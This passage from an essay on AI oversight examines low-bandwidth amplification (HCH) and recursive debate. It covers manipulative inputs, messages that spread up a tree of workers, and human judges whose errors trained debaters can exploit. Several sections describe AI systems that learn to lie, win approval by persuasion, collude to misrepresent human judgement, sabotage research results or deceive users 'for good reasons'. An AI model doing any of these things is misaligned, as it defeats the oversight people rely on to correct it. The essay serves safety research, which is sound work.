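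He replies that individual workers don't need the lost expertise. As a tree, they need only a good policy for using outside sources, and they can store what they learn. They could consult a dictionary, run a translation program or hire a human translator who reads the whole sentence, and treat the result as evidence to check. This restores much of the lost ability if the workers can tell when to trust the source.

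It also brings back some of the danger. A translator who reads a whole letter can be misled by an argument in it, and the workers who receive her translation can't read enough of it to notice. Christiano acknowledges that the system would have to weigh the benefits of outside help against such risks. He claims only that his approach might isolate this problem from that of training the AI system.

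## Do small inputs actually limit manipulation?

A worker who reads ten words at a time can't take in a long argument for sabotage, but she can still believe a short falsehood. If she gets the false subanswer "Nothing in the contract overrides clause 14," which is only seven words long, she will report that the company may leave early. The input limit doesn't prevent this kind of error. Catching it requires another method, such as asking several workers the same question in different forms.

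Alignment researchers have also questioned how well small inputs protect against attacks. Most of their objections come from forum discussions, and few are based on experiments.

### Random tests and chosen inputs

Christiano's proposed search for attacks samples questions at random, as a well-meaning person might think them up. A model trained to influence its reader wouldn't choose at random. His measure of complexity can describe such a source too. If the source sends question Q with probability η(Q), and the well-meaning person would pick it with probability µ(Q), the complexity of the source is the largest value, over all questions, of

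log<sub>2</sub>(η(Q) / µ(Q))

This is roughly the number of bits of selection needed to turn random questions into the ones that the source sends.

Suppose a red team tests 100 million random questions and finds no attack. It can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 3 in 100 million such questions. At that rate, a tree of 1.1 billion workers could still run into about 33 of them. The test also gives little assurance against a source that applies more than about 27 bits of selection, because such a source could find attacks too rare to turn up in 100 million random tries.

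The reply is to allow only a finite set of inputs and have people check every one. If the set has 100 million members, even a perfect optimiser can apply at most 27 bits of selection to a single input, because the most it can do is pick the best member of the set, which people have already checked. The check has to be systematic, because people who drew 100 million times at random from 100 million equally likely inputs would miss about 37% of them.

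This works only if the limit covers everything a worker reads while she handles a question. If she may read five answers, each from a set of 100 million, there are 10<sup>40</sup> combinations, far more than the 10<sup>30</sup> inputs that Christiano considers unsafe. One objector pointed out that a short message need only make the worker ask a question whose answer takes the persuasion a step further. She could therefore read a long argument in instalments if the limit applied only to each message, but a limit on the total leaves her very few questions to ask.

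Nobody knows how short a manipulative input can be. Books and pamphlets have converted many people to an ideology, and converting a careful reader in 280 characters would be much harder. But an input might work without making any argument, much as flashing lights can cause a seizure, and we can't use intuitions about arguments to judge how short such an input could be.

### Messages that spread through the tree

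One critic of HCH imagines a worker near the bottom who ignores her question and replies instead with something she says the person at the top urgently needs to know, along with an argument for it. If the argument convinces its reader, he passes it on. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and the workers above would have to choose between them. The messages that reach the top are the ones people are most inclined to pass on, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if all the workers mean well. Habitually leaving out the evidence against an answer can have the same effect, because the answer then looks stronger and may be passed further up.

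A simple calculation shows when this matters. Take the tree of ten levels in which everyone asks ten subquestions. Suppose one worker in a million starts such a message, which makes about 1,100 messages in all, and each reader passes it on with probability r. The average number that reach the top is

10<sup>−6</sup> × (1 + 10r + (10r)<sup>2</sup> + … + (10r)<sup>9</sup>)

| Chance that each reader passes the message on | Average number of messages that reach the top |
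|---|---|
| 5% | 0.000002 |
| 10% | 0.00001 |
| 30% | 0.03 |
| 50% | 2.4 |

If readers pass a message on more than 10% of the time, each extra level of the tree contributes more messages than the level before it, because every worker has ten others below her. Differences in appeal also compound. A message that half of all readers pass on is ten times as likely to survive one step as a message that 5% pass on, and a billion times as likely to survive nine.

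Bounded input should lower r. A worker can't fit the argument into a ten-word answer, and developers can leave urgent appeals out of the approved set. The worker could put the argument in a separate message and send up a reference to it, but the workers above her would forward the reference without reading the argument, so it couldn't persuade them. The person who asked the original question might open it, so the limit protects that person only if it also applies to the final answer.

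Christiano accepts that a group can select for harmful patterns even when every member cooperates. He thinks that applying amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably solve the problem, but that researchers lack the tools to analyse it. Another proposal is to have a second set of workers read the records of the first and remove anyone who seems corrupted, which would roughly double the cost.

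Workers could also run experiments on some subquestions, which might expose a popular falsehood. The critic who described the spreading messages said this would make him much more optimistic. He also expected copies of himself to watch for such messages, though he wasn't confident, and he was more pessimistic about most other people.

Wei Dai doubted that the failures of human institutions are a good guide to HCH, because people in institutions, unlike copies of one person, have different interests. The critic replied that start-ups of about 20 people who share a goal also have a lot of trouble coordinating.

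### Attractors

A pattern can also persist without anyone urging others to pass it on. An attractor here means a set of messages where a person who receives one tends to write another. Very sad text might be an example, if it reliably leads readers to write more sad text.

A lasting attractor is also self-correcting, so a message slightly outside the pattern still leads the reader back into it. A precisely designed string that brainwashes its reader would make a poor attractor, because a small change could break it. Larger attractors would probably look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour. Some could be useful, such as a pattern in which careful answers prompt more careful answers.

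HCH may be especially prone to attractors because every worker is a copy of the same person. If she starts in an unproductive frame of mind, so does every copy. She might ask the copies for arguments that could change her mind, but the same prejudices would shape both their search and her reading of the results.

Bounded input does little about this, since each worker already has the disposition before she reads any message. Short messages might even make it harder to overcome, because they have less room for the detail that would let a worker see her mistake.

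The strongest defence of HCH is that reliable copies of a group of researchers, given enough time, could work out anything the researchers could, so the copies are bound to get stuck only if the researchers are too. But a researcher carries her whole memory from one day to the next and argues with people unlike herself, while the copies exchange short texts with each other. Replacing the single person with a varied team would restore some of that disagreement. All of this is speculation about how people would behave, and the researcher who proposed the idea of attractors in HCH presented it as speculation.

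### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

Honest and careful answers can combine into something that none of the workers would have approved. Christiano's example of asking what the user wants and then which behaviour best achieves it carries this danger, because the first answer is bound to leave something out.

Suppose that it is now September, and the manager asks how the company can leave the supply contract at the lowest cost. The workers answer these questions:

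1. What does the manager want? "To leave the contract at the lowest cost."
2. What ends the initial period? "A signed acceptance certificate."
3. Which dates would make the notice period already over? "A certificate dated March and a notice dated April."
4. What would leaving cost with today's dates? "£90,000, for ninety days of deliveries."
5. What would it cost with the earlier dates? "Nothing."
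6. Which costs less, £90,000 or nothing? "Nothing."

The tree recommends backdating two documents, which is fraud. One worker supplied the dates by answering a question about a calendar, and another made the choice after seeing only two numbers. The manager would have rejected the plan, but the request for "the lowest cost" left out that she wanted to stay within the law.

Adding a question about whether the plan is lawful would catch this plan, but not a lawful one that ruins the company's relationship with a supplier it will need next year. A broader question, such as whether the manager would object, covers both. But the workers have to split that question too, and the pieces will include only the objections that somebody thought of.

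Christiano agrees that common sense is not enough here. Whoever splits the questions has to understand which kinds of optimisation cause harm and avoid them. He thinks a sufficiently paranoid person might manage this already, but he mainly expects theoretical progress to provide the solution. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders describes a simpler option for high-bandwidth oversight, which is to give one highly competent person a summary of the relevant factors. That person might decide well without an explicit theory of good decisions, but would have to read enough text to be open to persuasion again.

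### Accurate pieces of a misleading whole

In the contract example, the tree produced a plan that nobody intended. Someone outside the tree can also exploit the fact that no worker sees the whole.

Suppose the supplier has made 400 deliveries, 40 of them late, and tries to prove that it is reliable by submitting records of 60 that all arrived on time. Sixty workers check one delivery each and find every record accurate. Another worker adds up the results and wrongly reports that the supplier is always punctual. A random sample of 60 would contain no late deliveries only about once in 1,000 times. The selection would therefore be obvious to anyone who has all the records, but a worker who checks a single delivery could not detect it.

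Workers in the tree can ask about the file as a whole without any of them reading all of it. One could ask how many deliveries the company's records show, and another could ask for those missing from the file. Together they might do this more thoroughly than one tired person reading the whole file. But a worker has to think of asking, and a clue that might prompt her, such as a gap in the dates between February and May, is visible only to someone who sees several entries together. Developers could require workers to ask whether every file is complete, a rule that works against tricks people already know about.

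### Where would an adversary come from?

Unlike debate, amplification doesn't reward any component for convincing the worker. Defenders of HCH conclude that harmful inputs are much less of a worry than the number of possible inputs suggests. People have written few texts in all of history that could turn a careful reader against her own goals. A tree that thinks the way people do should rarely come across one by accident, so HCH would be safe from such inputs as long as it doesn't create an adversary that searches for them.

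To avoid creating one, workers could follow a rulebook that might forbid open-ended computer searches and allow a worker to reply that she can't safely answer a question. The rule about searches matters because we can infer little from human history about what a computer might find. For example, a worker who uses a powerful theorem prover to check her assumptions might get back a valid proof that someone will carry out a terrible threat unless she disobeys her instructions.

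A rulebook has drawbacks. One version would have workers refuse political questions, including some that people most need help with. A model that learned to follow the rules in training might also break them in a situation that training didn't cover.

The defence also depends on there being no adversary outside the tree. A competitor with its own AI system could search for a message that looks harmless but leads the workers to write a harmful question later. One defender of HCH conceded that he had assumed no such competitor would have access. Such access is hard to rule out for a system that reads contracts, emails or websites written by other people.

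The workers themselves might also decide to mislead the user for what they consider good reasons. One commenter imagined a worker who is asked for the capital of France but knows that only the answer "42" will save the world. A faithful imitation of a well-meaning person would answer "42". Small inputs probably make this less likely, because a worker who sees one fragment rarely knows who is asking or what is at stake.

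### What distillation and selection add

After distillation, a worker reads answers from the trained model X, and rewarding X for the overseer's approval would optimise those answers to win approval. Ought's later work shifted from splitting up the task of answering questions to splitting up the task of evaluating answers, which suits training by reward. One critic said he would be much more optimistic about amplification if X learned its answers by imitation and developers used rewards only to make X more transparent.

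With enough computation, a reward-based training process can find an attack by trial and error, without a plan. The usual reply is that training changes a model gradually, so overseers who inspect it along the way should see clumsy attempts before a successful one. This assumes that the early attempts look like attacks and that the overseers are still cooperating when they see them.

With a small approved set, training could teach X which of 100 million checked messages gets the best reaction, but X couldn't invent a new one. It could still learn to lie, because "yes" is harmless in itself and checking the approved set can't show whether X will say it when the true answer is "no".

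Selection can also mislead workers when nobody has trained X to persuade. Suppose workers propose 10,000 explanations for an experimental result, and ten of them are right. A checker accepts every right explanation and only 1% of the wrong ones. She therefore accepts ten right explanations and about 100 wrong ones, so about 91% of them are false. The wrong explanations that get through are the ones best suited to passing her check, even though the workers who proposed them were only trying to help.

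Christiano hopes more broadly that the tree will know enough to see through X. In *Towards formalizing universality*, he introduces a condition called ascription universality. Roughly, a question-answering system meets this condition if it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. He believes the alignment of amplification largely depends on whether HCH meets it. If HCH does, we shouldn't expect a computation to succeed in tricking the system.

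A reader asked whether "expect" meant only a probability above one half. The answer matters because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of plans. If each of 100 independent plans had a 1% chance of working, there would be a 63% chance that at least one worked.

Bounding the input may also make the condition harder to meet, because workers lose some skills. Christiano calls it a key question whether such an "impoverished overseer" remains universal. The limit could therefore make each worker harder to manipulate but the tree as a whole less able to detect manipulation.

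According to Saunders, Christiano thinks developers may be able to do without the limit. They would accept that high-bandwidth workers can be manipulated and use training methods that improve the final model's worst-case behaviour. Christiano still considers low-bandwidth oversight the most likely solution.

### False claims among language-model agents

*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) measured how falsehoods spread among groups of AI agents. Groups of five agents had to work out where an object had ended up. Each agent had seen only some of the object's moves, but together they had seen enough to find the answer. They exchanged testimony, discussed it for three rounds and voted. The agents in each group were all copies of the same model, which was GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-v4-pro or Grok-4.5.

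When every agent was honest, a majority of the group found the right place in 72.5% of 360 runs. When one key witness lied, only 14.2% of groups had a correct majority. These figures exclude the key witness's own vote. Discussion widened the gap, raising the share of honest groups with a correct majority by 10.8 percentage points and the share of deceived groups with a majority for the false answer by 15.8 points.

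The false account also travelled further. By the last round, agents who had picked up only the false account were on average 2.7 steps from the original testimony, compared with 1.3 for those who had picked up only the true one. More than half of the agents had picked up both, and fewer than 45% of these voted for the truth.

In a further test with GPT-5.5, false testimony still misled groups when the key witness left before the discussion. After false testimony, 31% of the groups reached a correct majority, compared with 78% when the witness had provided no information. Yan and colleagues also added to the discussion three observers who had seen none of the moves. Majorities for the false answer fell by 90%, but correct majorities also became rarer. The observers could tell that something was in dispute but couldn't settle it, like workers who see no evidence firsthand.

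The liar was one of only two agents who had seen the object's last move, so the others had good reason to take its account seriously. They also read every public message in full, so the groups resemble high-bandwidth workers more than low-bandwidth ones. Yan and colleagues warn against applying the results directly to groups of people.

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines debates in which no agent is malicious but one has received a false passage. Yan and colleagues cite it as part of the evidence that honest agents may keep false information and pass it on.

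*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how honest agents may accept, remember and republish a false claim, so that their memory can keep it circulating after whoever made it up is no longer involved. Low-bandwidth workers have no memory, but distillation could have the same effect. If the tree gives a false answer in one round and X learns it, X will supply it as a subanswer in the next.

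Reading the messages may not be enough to trace such influence. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), agents spread persuasion to others the original persuader could not reach, and many changes of belief did not show in what the agents wrote. The experiment used four language models and public policy statements, and its results were not compared with human data.

*Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that who communicates with whom affects whether a group amplifies or suppresses errors. It recommends recording where each claim came from and having agents verify one another's claims. In an amplification tree, workers at the same level don't read each other's answers, which should slow the spread of errors between them. But as an error moves up the tree, there are fewer and fewer people left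 who could stop it.

### Human workers

Nobody appears to have measured how often human workers are manipulated at different input sizes. The persuasion experiments did not test limits as strict as those proposed for low-bandwidth workers, and Ought's film-review experiment compared ways of presenting a claim, not length limits.

A direct test would give people questions with known answers and messages from a model trained to mislead them. Researchers could cap the total each person reads at 10, 40, 150 or 900 words and record how often people answer wrongly under each limit. They could also ask each person what they would tell the next worker, to estimate r in the calculation above.

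Such a test could show whether smaller inputs reduce ordinary mistakes, but it would reveal much less about rare attacks. If nobody stopped cooperating in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000. At that rate, about 1.1 million workers in a tree of 1.1 billion would stop cooperating.

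## Can debate show the human only a small part of the argument?

Recursive debate can cut the human's reading as far as low-bandwidth amplification does, which gives a worker a few dozen words at most. The debaters split the original claim into subclaims, pick one they disagree about, split that one, and continue until they reach a subclaim simple enough for a human to judge. Her verdict on that subclaim decides the debate. However, the two systems competing to win the debate choose what she reads.

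### One pixel of a picture

Irving and colleagues built a website where people could try this with photographs. Two debaters see a picture of a cat or a dog, and the judge sees only a blank background. One debater must tell the truth about the animal and the other must lie. They can write messages and draw boxes on the background, and each may reveal one pixel per game. Neither can lie about the colour of a revealed pixel.

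Suppose the picture shows a cat, but Bob claims it shows a dog. Alice draws a small box and says that its centre is the cat's green eye. Bob can't admit this, so he says that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the box. They go on until they disagree about a single pixel and Bob has no plausible answer left. Alice reveals the pixel and wins.

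The debaters can settle many points without revealing anything. If Alice states a pixel's colour and Bob doesn't use his one pixel to contradict her, he in effect admits she is right.

Irving and colleagues played the game informally and found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play. They left formal experiments for later. Their judge also read the debaters' messages, but in a fully recursive version the judge would see only the last question, such as "Is the pixel at row 212, column 340 green?" Those nine words are too few to contain an argument for sabotage. But a picture of a million pixels offers a million such questions, so choosing one can involve up to 20 bits of selection by the debaters.

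The final step of a debate can be easy to judge even when the subject is hard. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which the debaters narrow their dispute to a single inference. Both debaters agree that the "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", and that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique. Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of these objects can still see that its uniqueness follows from what the debaters have agreed.

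### Judging one subclaim instead of a whole debate

Marie Buhl, a researcher at AISI posting as Marie_DB, argues that people can probably judge a small subproblem more easily than a whole debate. The debaters find the subclaim on which they are most likely to win. She also expects recursion to favour honesty, because a debater can lose over a single inconsistency or manipulative move and can't hide it among many other claims.

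The evidence that debate can do this is weak. In Ought's film-review experiment, splitting a claim into subclaims made judges only slightly more accurate. In the physics debates that Barnes and Christiano studied, narrowing the dispute let dishonest debaters exploit ambiguous wording.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) works out what else would have to be true. A safety case sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a given setting. This one concerns an AI agent that does research for an AI company in an offline data centre and might sabotage the work by producing false results. It is a sketch because parts of it depend on research that nobody has done yet.

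The argument compares debate with an imaginary computation called M, which would produce every argument and counterargument and have a judge rule on every path through them. With ten subclaims per claim and five rounds, M would need 100,000 verdicts for one question. Debate follows only one path, but if both debaters play well, it should reach nearly the same answer as M.

Irving describes both debate and amplification as ways to speed up a large computation of this kind. Safety depends on whether the full computation would give safe answers, even if it were changed slightly, and on whether training produces a system that matches it. If people systematically misjudge the leaves, the full computation may reach the wrong answer, and a perfectly played debate will reproduce it.

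The sketch therefore holds only if people's judgements have limited systematic error and the model that imitates those judgements during training adds little error of its own. Buhl and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out over training. To measure the systematic ones, they suggest trial debates in subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but someone who judges mathematics well may not judge a research plan well. In other subjects, researchers could check for known biases but might miss unknown ones. The imitating model might also misrepresent human judgement deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

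Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts to secure, and they don't think the overall argument is strong with current techniques.

### A low error rate on the wrong questions

The requirement could be that people answer at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions wrongly. Irving proposes this in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, but points out that it means little until someone specifies which questions.

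Suppose a judge can face 10,000 ordinary questions, all equally likely. She always gets 100 of them wrong and the rest right, so her error rate is 1%. If trained debaters send her 1,000 leaves and draw half of them from those 100 questions, her error rate rises to 50%, although her judgement hasn't changed.

This takes little selection. Each faulty question now comes up 50 times as often as before, which corresponds to log<sub>2</sub>(50), or about 5.6, bits of selection. A debater applies the same amount by choosing the best of 50 drafts.

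Something similar happened in Irving and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits. The classifier's mistakes were scattered across the digits when it saw six random pixels, but the successful lies clustered on 8 and 9 when the two programs chose the pixels. The dishonest program could easily pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so an honest program couldn't refute an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

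The honest program still won most of these games, so clustered errors don't necessarily defeat debate. But the researchers knew every right answer in that game, so they could see where the lies clustered.

A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes in training. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study debaters who have to learn the judge's standards from her verdicts. They prove that, for some problems, a learner makes at most d mistakes when every verdict is right, but k wrong verdicts force it to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k.

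With d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts in 10,000 debates, the formula gives on the order of 1,000 mistakes by the learner, so a 1% error rate for the judge becomes about 10% for the learner. The corresponding formula for ordinary learning from labelled examples gives about 140 mistakes. Both figures ignore constant factors. Lechner and colleagues also constructed the hard problems for the proof, so real training might be less sensitive to wrong verdicts.

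Buhl and colleagues' safety case shows why the error rate matters. They assume that every remaining error could be as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent can get away with. An agent that takes 1,000 actions could take about 10 bad ones at an error rate of 1%, but 500 at an error rate of 50%.

Christiano's argument for amplification also relies on a set of typical questions. He calls a question simple if a well-meaning person would be fairly likely to ask it. But he wants every question below some level of complexity to be free of attacks, so a low average rate of attacks would not be enough. The subquestions in amplification also come from workers trying to find the right answer, not from opponents looking for the judge's weak points.

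But his argument covers only attacks, not ordinary mistakes. A worker could be safe from every attack and still get 1% of simple questions wrong. If a trained model or an outside document influences which questions the worker sees, that 1% could come up just as often in an amplification tree as in a debate.

### Letting the opponent overwrite answers

Buhl and colleagues suggest that debaters might block questions on which people are likely to be biased. Irving's post develops a stricter rule for debates in which Alice defends a claim and Bob attacks it:

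1. Bob chooses a classifier, which marks certain questions as unreliable.
2. The classifier may mark at most a fraction ε of questions.
3. If the debate needs a human's answer to a marked question, Bob can replace that answer with anything he likes.

Bob doesn't have to show that the human was wrong. If Alice still wins, her argument would hold despite any set of errors of that size. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when such an argument exists.

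A classifier that covers every possible question is too large for Bob to write down, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, after the debaters have the question but before they argue about it. Cliff decides whether to reject a particular human answer, and is reset each time so that he can't adapt to the debate. To check that he doesn't reject too many, the protocol samples ordinary questions, without needing human answers to them. With ε at 1%, he should reject no more than about 10 in 1,000.

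Cliff would have to work out a good strategy before he knew how the debate would go. Irving thinks it may be possible to build Cliff gradually as the debate proceeds, but doesn't know how. Irving is also unsure what the rule guarantees when the debaters have limited computing power.

Choosing which questions to measure ε on is still a problem. Researchers may not know how often people face each kind of ordinary question. They can observe which questions trained debaters send, but measuring ε on those doesn't make people better at answering them. In the example above, a rule that lets Bob overwrite 1% of the debaters' questions would leave most of the judge's errors in place.

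### How much support can a claim afford to lose?

Wei Dai objected in a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* that nobody can measure ε on questions without known answers. Irving suggested comparing judges with larger, more expert teams, but this works only if researchers also know how common each question is, which he concedes is hard to determine.

Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it slightly. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". It gives the largest error rate at which the system can still make progress, which may be smaller than people's actual error rate.

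Dai also worried that a few answers might determine who wins the debate. He imagined replacing the human with a device that correctly determines whether any computer program will eventually stop. Alice claims that a particular program stops, but can't prove it herself. The answers that bear on this program are a tiny fraction of the answers about all programs, so Bob can overwrite them all and Alice loses. Dai asked whether Bob picks his classifier after seeing the question, which he does in the version with Cliff. Irving's reply dealt only with how to set ε.

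The same difficulty arises with everyday claims. Suppose people face a million ordinary questions, all equally likely. Alice says that a supplier usually delivers on time and cites 400 records, 360 of which show on-time delivery. Bob has to overwrite 160 answers to remove her majority.

| ε | Answers Bob may overwrite | Can Alice still win? |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | No, Bob can overwrite all 400 |
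| 0.1% | 1,000 | No, Bob can overwrite all 400 |
| 0.01% | 100 | Yes, Bob needs 160 |

Alice has plenty of evidence, but all of it comes from a narrow subset of ordinary questions. The contract dispute is worse because the company may leave early only if several conditions all hold, so Bob needs to overwrite just one answer.

The rule would be much easier to satisfy if it measured errors as a fraction of the answers that Alice's argument uses. 1% of Alice's records is only four, too few to overturn her claim. Li and colleagues describe a protocol by Chen and others for computations whose result survives errors in a small fraction of the answers they use. If a false claim needs errors in more than 1% of the answers behind it, checking one of those answers at random has at least a 1% chance of exposing an error.

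But a systematic error could affect all the records together. If the supplier writes 4 March as 04/03 and the judge reads it as April 3, she may misjudge most of the deliveries. Irving's rule protects against this by letting Bob overwrite a whole topic, but that also makes it reject many true claims. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too crude, because tired or rushed people make more mistakes and manipulation produces mistakes in a predictable direction.

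A claim that fails Irving's test may still be true, but the system can't establish it. One defence of accepting this limit is that human judgement is like Newtonian physics, which is wrong in general but reliable within the range where people have tested it. Scientists noticed some of the limits of Newtonian physics long before they had a better theory. An AI system might similarly explain that a question lies beyond the range where human judgement is reliable, and leave it unanswered. A sceptic replied that nobody can define that range precisely, and that competitors may exploit the questions left open.

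### How many judgements does a debate need?

A human judge who doesn't err can settle a very large dispute by looking at very little of it. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict.

Suppose the answer depends on a computation by a million logic gates, each of which combines two inputs into one output. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either points to one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs or accepts Alice's work. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits because 2<sup>20</sup> is about a million. She then reads the three bits Alice gave for that gate's two inputs and output. If Alice wrote that an AND gate turned a 1 and a 0 into a 1, Bob wins. The judge has read 23 bits, which is below the smaller of Christiano's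 two limits for an amplification worker (27 bits).

For a computation with s gates, the human needs to read at most log<sub>2</sub>(s) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that for every problem an efficient debate can decide, the number of bits read grows logarithmically with the length of the input. They say that about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem, but that is close to the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit of its input. Their own bound gives 43 bits for a computation with a trillion gates, which is still very little reading.

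Only the judge has less work to do. Alice has to write out a million values, and the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Checking a gate also doesn't involve opinion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem what happens when the protocol has to ask people what they value.

Protocols that do model human judgement tend to need more human judgements. Li and colleagues' method may take thousands of debates to expose one lie, and the bound for doubly-efficient debate with disagreeing raters is in the millions of ratings for a single step. If a judge always gets the final question wrong, repeating the debate or showing the judge only a short transcript does not correct the error.

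### Does debate need the same tree as HCH?

HCH gives right answers if people can split each question into smaller ones, answer the smallest correctly, and combine correct subanswers without error. If debaters can use the same tree of questions, giving the subanswers as reasons for each claim, then anyone who trusts HCH has grounds to trust debate.

Alignment researchers have disagreed about whether debate needs such a tree. On one view, the judge can accept a claim that survives the best available objections, so she only has to recognise when an objection defeats a claim and doesn't need to know how to split up the question.

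A critic replied that this seems to bring the tree back in another form. Every claim now depends on a further question, "What is the best objection to this?", and the human relies on the debaters to find the answer. She still has to judge the other leaves and combine the answers. The researcher who proposed the first view doubted that it implied such a tree, and the discussion didn't settle the matter.

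An argument can also be circular if its questions don't keep getting smaller. A debater might justify "8 − 5 = 2" by saying that 2 + 5 = 8, and justify that by saying that 8 − 5 = 2. HCH has the same weakness. One worker, asked for 100 + 100, might ask a second for 2 × 100, and the second might ask a third for 100 + 100. If the third answers 150, everyone above gives the same answer, and no worker sees the loop.

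In a debate, the opponent can point out a loop if it is short enough to appear in the transcript. If it is longer, an honest debater could argue early that the debate can't settle the question in the time allowed. Irving and colleagues want judges to reward such admissions of ignorance when the debater can justify them.

But a judge who sees only the final subclaim also can't see whether the argument is circular. One proposed remedy is to deduct part of a debater's score each time it takes a claim a level deeper. A debater with a sound argument loses points until it reaches something the judge can check, and then wins, while one with a circular argument keeps losing points because it never reaches such a claim. If neither debater goes deeper, the judge sees two unsupported answers and trusts neither.

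Buhl and colleagues also warn that a debater might define a term differently in different subclaims, so that each looks true on its own. In the contract dispute, "accepted" could mean "kept the goods" in one subclaim and "signed a certificate" in another. Even M would miss this if its judges saw only the leaves. Cross-examination can expose the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate has no such check.

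The judge could catch some of these tricks herself if she read every claim on the path to the leaf. But if the path had five claims of 30 words each, she would be reading 150 words written by debaters trying to win. That is the length of a single speech in Khan and colleagues' debates, and about four times the 38 words that Saunders gives for the larger of Christiano's limits.
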